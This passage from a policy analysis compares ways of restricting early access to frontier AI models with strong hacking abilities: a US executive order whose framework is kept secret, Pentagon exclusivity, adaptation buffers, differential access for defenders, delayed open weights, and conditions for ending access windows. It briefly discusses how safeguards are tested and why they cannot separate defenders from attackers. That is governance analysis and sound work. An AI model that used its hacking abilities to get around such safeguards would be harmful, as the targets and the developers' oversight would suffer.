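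The order rules out a mandatory licence, but developers may find the voluntary framework hard to refuse. TechTarget points out that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request before agencies had finished designing the framework. The limited preview seems to have lasted about two weeks, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) is dated 26 June and the full card 9 July.

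#### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to write the detailed rules, and they met the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported two days later that the White House would not say what the rules were, who had seen them or when companies would use them. The rules were still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

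The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies in August. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the selection generally left out smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights. Twenty-eight organisations from the political left and right asked the president in September to publish the framework, in a letter led by two campaign groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. A group of senators had already asked for the standards behind limits on access, arguing that clear rules would preserve the incentive to build and use American models (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

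The charge that secrecy favours large firms is plausible, because companies that have read the rules can schedule tests, write contracts and tell investors when they expect to launch, while others must guess. The White House defends the order as a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Officials also have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

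That reason doesn't apply to the procedure. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long each step takes and how a developer can appeal without revealing any questions. The disadvantage to small firms may also be limited for now, because most of their models probably fall below the NSA's threshold. But open-weight models match the hacking abilities of frontier models within four to seven months, so some of their developers could soon need to know the rules unless the threshold rises.

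### Proposals for a window with a purpose

#### An exclusive window for the Pentagon

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes that the US military get new models before foreign competitors can distil them. Defence officials would work inside the leading AI companies and look for large improvements in models still under development. When they found one, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive access, which it would use to build the model into its own systems.

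The window would only delay the start of copying. If a competitor needs five months to copy a model and the Pentagon has it for one month first, the military is ahead for six months at most. The window would not slow competitors' own research.

Elbaum acknowledges that access is only a first step, because the armed forces must still adapt, test and deploy the model. A new frontier model is released about every seven weeks, so the military might not finish adapting one until a better one is already on sale. His second proposal, a permanent process for adapting new models quickly, is therefore at least as important as the access window.

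Under Elbaum's plan, software companies, hospitals and banks would have to wait unless they got access alongside the military. The military depends on much of the same commercial software as everyone else, so exclusive Pentagon access could make it less safe by delaying software fixes at Microsoft or Cisco. The plan would also need to offer developers payments or other incentives, since they lose sales while only one customer has their model.

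#### Adaptation buffers and differential access

An adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, support restricting access to lengthen this buffer but think the extra time achieves little by itself. They compare restricting access to a Covid-19 lockdown, which helps only if people develop and distribute vaccines before it ends. China kept the virus out for about two years, but many of its elderly people were unvaccinated when it reopened, and a wave of deaths followed.

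Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models usually lag the frontier by about eight months. More recent estimates for hacking are four to seven months, which implies a shorter buffer.

They also acknowledge that a buffer delays the benefits of a model, makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims and creates a division between organisations that have the model and those that don't. Society would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a buffer despite these drawbacks.

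Ee and Kraprayoon recommend using the buffer for differential access, a term they introduced in 2025 for widening the capability gap between defenders and attackers. This means keeping a model from attackers and, in three stages, helping defenders use it.

Governments would choose whom to help first. They could favour cloud and security companies because each protects many customers, or power and water suppliers because a failure there would do the most damage. Developers, security firms and national laboratories would then turn the general model into a tool that works in, say, a hospital. They could test it on a digital copy of the hospital's network before using it on the real one. The American health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on automatic repair tools for hospitals. Finally, engineers would install the tools at organisations that lack technical staff.

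The evidence supports this emphasis on repair and staff. Open-source maintainers fell behind on Anthropic's reports, and small American banks lacked the money and processing power to use Mythos Preview. Extending the window by another three months would not solve either problem.

Setting priorities means that some defenders come last. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetted access protects large companies but leaves the independent maintainers of the code they rely on to deal with the flaws the new tools find. Ee and Kraprayoon partly answer this by giving priority to software that many sectors share, including open-source packages. Their programme would still need public money and officials who could identify the right packages.

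#### Equal access for outside safety researchers

Some AI safety researchers want outside groups to get the same models as a developer's own staff, at about the same time. To study how a model behaves, these groups may need a version with fewer safeguards or permission to train it further. They also need ordinary user access, with enough capacity to run the model at scale, to speed up their own research.

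The second purpose becomes more important as models get better at research. Suppose a developer's unreleased model makes its staff four times as productive, while the best public model makes outsiders twice as productive. Ten outsiders would then do as much work as five employees. If the developer's staff use most of their extra productivity to build stronger models, outside safety research falls further behind each month the developer keeps its model to itself. METR's review found that Anthropic had used unreleased models in roughly this way.

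Developers can reply that anyone with access might leak secrets or misuse the model. That risk is real, but if 1,000 employees already have access, adding 50 carefully vetted outsiders should not increase the risk of a leak much. Outsiders who depend on a developer for access may also hesitate to criticise it. A contract that guarantees their right to publish would help, provided it also limits what the developer may redact.

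The European Union's code of practice already mentions giving evaluation teams the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Outside researchers would probably make good use of earlier access, since testing times have been short in recent years. Apollo Research, for example, did not produce a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it had too little time.

#### Open weights after a fixed delay

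Under another proposal, a developer would sell a closed model for a fixed period and then publish its weights. After that, companies could run the model themselves, so no government order or business decision could cut them off from it, as they were cut off from Fable 5. Researchers could also examine the model without permission.

The table shows how the danger would depend on the delay, using Epoch's figures of 14 points of progress a year and an open-weight gap of about 8 points.

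| Delay before the weights appear | Distance behind the frontier | Compared with the best existing open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 4.5 points stronger |
| 7 months | about 8 points | about equal |
| 12 months | 14 points | 6 points weaker |

An average frontier model held back for a year would give attackers little that they couldn't already download, but after only three months it would still give them a substantial improvement. Models differ greatly, however, and one that was unusually good at hacking, such as Mythos Preview, might need a longer delay than its general score implied.

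The rule would also affect the lag the calculation depends on. If several leading developers published their weights after seven months, open-weight developers could build on those models and catch up faster, and seven months would soon be too short. Since nobody can recall published weights, the developer should check each model before the date instead of publishing automatically.

#### More exclusivity in return for tests

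A government could also reward verified safety work with longer exclusivity, as American law does for drug companies that test their products in children. The adopted regimes do almost the reverse by widening access after more testing, as OpenAI does with Astra's abilities and Google did when it opened Argon to paying users. Developers therefore already have a reward for finishing their tests early, since they can start selling sooner.

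Extra exclusivity would have value only if the government delayed competitors' models, including safer ones, as a drug regulator delays generic copies. Stricter enforcement against distillation would do less harm, but it would most benefit developers whose models are easy to copy, regardless of how good their safety work is. Paying for the tests directly avoids both problems.

### The regimes side by side

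| Regime or proposal | First access | Length | What ends the period | Who decides | Main findings for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Chosen researchers | Almost 9 months | No strong evidence of misuse | OpenAI | For: researchers studied each stage. Against: a copy appeared before the end |
| Trusted Access and Daybreak | Vetted defenders | No end date | Each user's approval | OpenAI | For: individuals can join. Against: Blue refuses most exploit work |
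| GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities | US government and selected defenders | No end date | OpenAI's confidence in the safeguards | OpenAI | For: the public gets the other abilities sooner. Against: some harmful requests succeed |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Red customers | Weeks for other Red customers, no public date | OpenAI's approval | OpenAI | For: it found many unknown flaws. Against: repairs take longer than searches |
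| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security partners | About 2 weeks | Further testing | Google | For: delay cost the public little. Against: too short for most repairs |
| US order | Federal government | Up to 30 days, then partners | Release to partners | Developer and government | For: enough time for a standard test. Against: detailed rules are secret |
| Pentagon window | US military | Negotiable | Public release | Pentagon and developer | For: nobody can distil outputs they can't see. Against: civilian repairs may wait |
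| Adaptation buffer | Depends on who prepares | Perhaps 4 to 7 months | Wide availability | Developers, including rivals | For: open-weight models lag by months. Against: time alone repairs nothing |
| Differential access | Priority defenders, with practical help | While the capability gap lasts | Attackers get equal tools | Governments and developers | For: repair is often the bottleneck. Against: some defenders come last |
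| Equal access for safety researchers | Outside researchers and staff together | Until public release | Public release | Developers, unless law requires it | For: many outside tests last only days. Against: more people could leak secrets |
| Open weights after a delay | Customers | Fixed, for example 12 months | A date | Developer or government | For: old models add little danger. Against: nobody can recall the weights |
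| Exclusivity in return for tests | The developer | Extra months | A date | Government | For: drug companies responded to it. Against: rivals and the public pay |

### Fixed dates and conditions

A window can end after a fixed time, as in the government's 30-day preview, or when somebody has met a condition, as in OpenAI's plan for Astra's hacking abilities.

A fixed release date lets everybody plan. A bank that knows it will get a model on 1 June can train staff and set aside money in May. Attackers' progress, meanwhile, won't depend on whether people agree that defenders have finished. The history of software flaws also suggests that companies fix them faster when they have a deadline. But a fixed date ignores how much work there is to do. Thirty days may be ample for a model that finds ten flaws and far too short for one that finds 10,000. Google's Project Zero allows a short grace period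 when a patch is nearly ready, which keeps pressure on companies without punishing them for being a few days late.

Qi's model also predicts that a mandatory delay would make developers announce AI models before finishing them. A minimum standard or continued work during the wait could prevent this, but either change would make the rule more like a condition for release than a fixed date.

Ending a window when a condition is met lets its length fit its purpose. If the purpose is repair, the window could end when users have installed patches for the most serious flaws, but that could take a long time. At the rate of the first 45 days of Anthropic's open-source scan, maintainers would need more than ten months to repair the 530 severe flaws reported to them. The rate would probably have improved, since most of the reports were recent, but ten months is longer than the usual open-weight lag.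 A window that lasted until no flaws remained would never end, because new ones keep appearing as software changes.

A more modest condition would cover a fixed list of flaws, such as those partners reported in the first month, and require patches on perhaps 80 per cent of affected systems. Checking this would require counting installations. Cloud companies can do that for their own servers, but nobody has a complete count for home routers or the control systems in small water plants. The condition might therefore suit browsers and phones, which update automatically and report their versions, better than the equipment that worries governments most.

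If the window is meant to make a model safe to sell, it could end when the model's safeguards pass a test. Developers control most of that work and can repeat it, so this condition is easier to meet than universal patching. A pass means only that the testers found no way around the safeguards in the time they had. Rewarding outside testers for each success would make a pass more convincing, and continued monitoring could catch some of what they missed.

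Whoever judges whether a condition has been met may have an interest in the answer. A developer with customers waiting may decide too early that its safeguards work. Partners who have an advantage over competitors may be slow to report that they have finished their repairs. An outside body could make the decision using a published measure, but it would need access to the companies' evidence and staff who understand the models. AISI and CAISI come closest to having both, although neither has a general power to stop a release.

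A combined rule could meet several of these objections. The window would end once the safeguards had passed an outside test and partners had repaired the flaws on the list, but no later than a set date. It would also end early if an equally capable open-weight model appeared, since defenders outside the programme would be waiting while attackers were not. The weakness is the final date, because a developer that wanted to sell could do little work and let the time run out.

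To prevent that, the final date could apply only to the parts of the model whose safeguards had passed. OpenAI released a model this way when it sold Astra without its full hacking abilities. Programmers and office workers would get the model on time, and a developer that wanted to sell the rest would have to finish the safeguards. But safeguards can't always tell defenders from attackers, because both start by asking the model to find a flaw, so some defenders would still face refusals after the final date.
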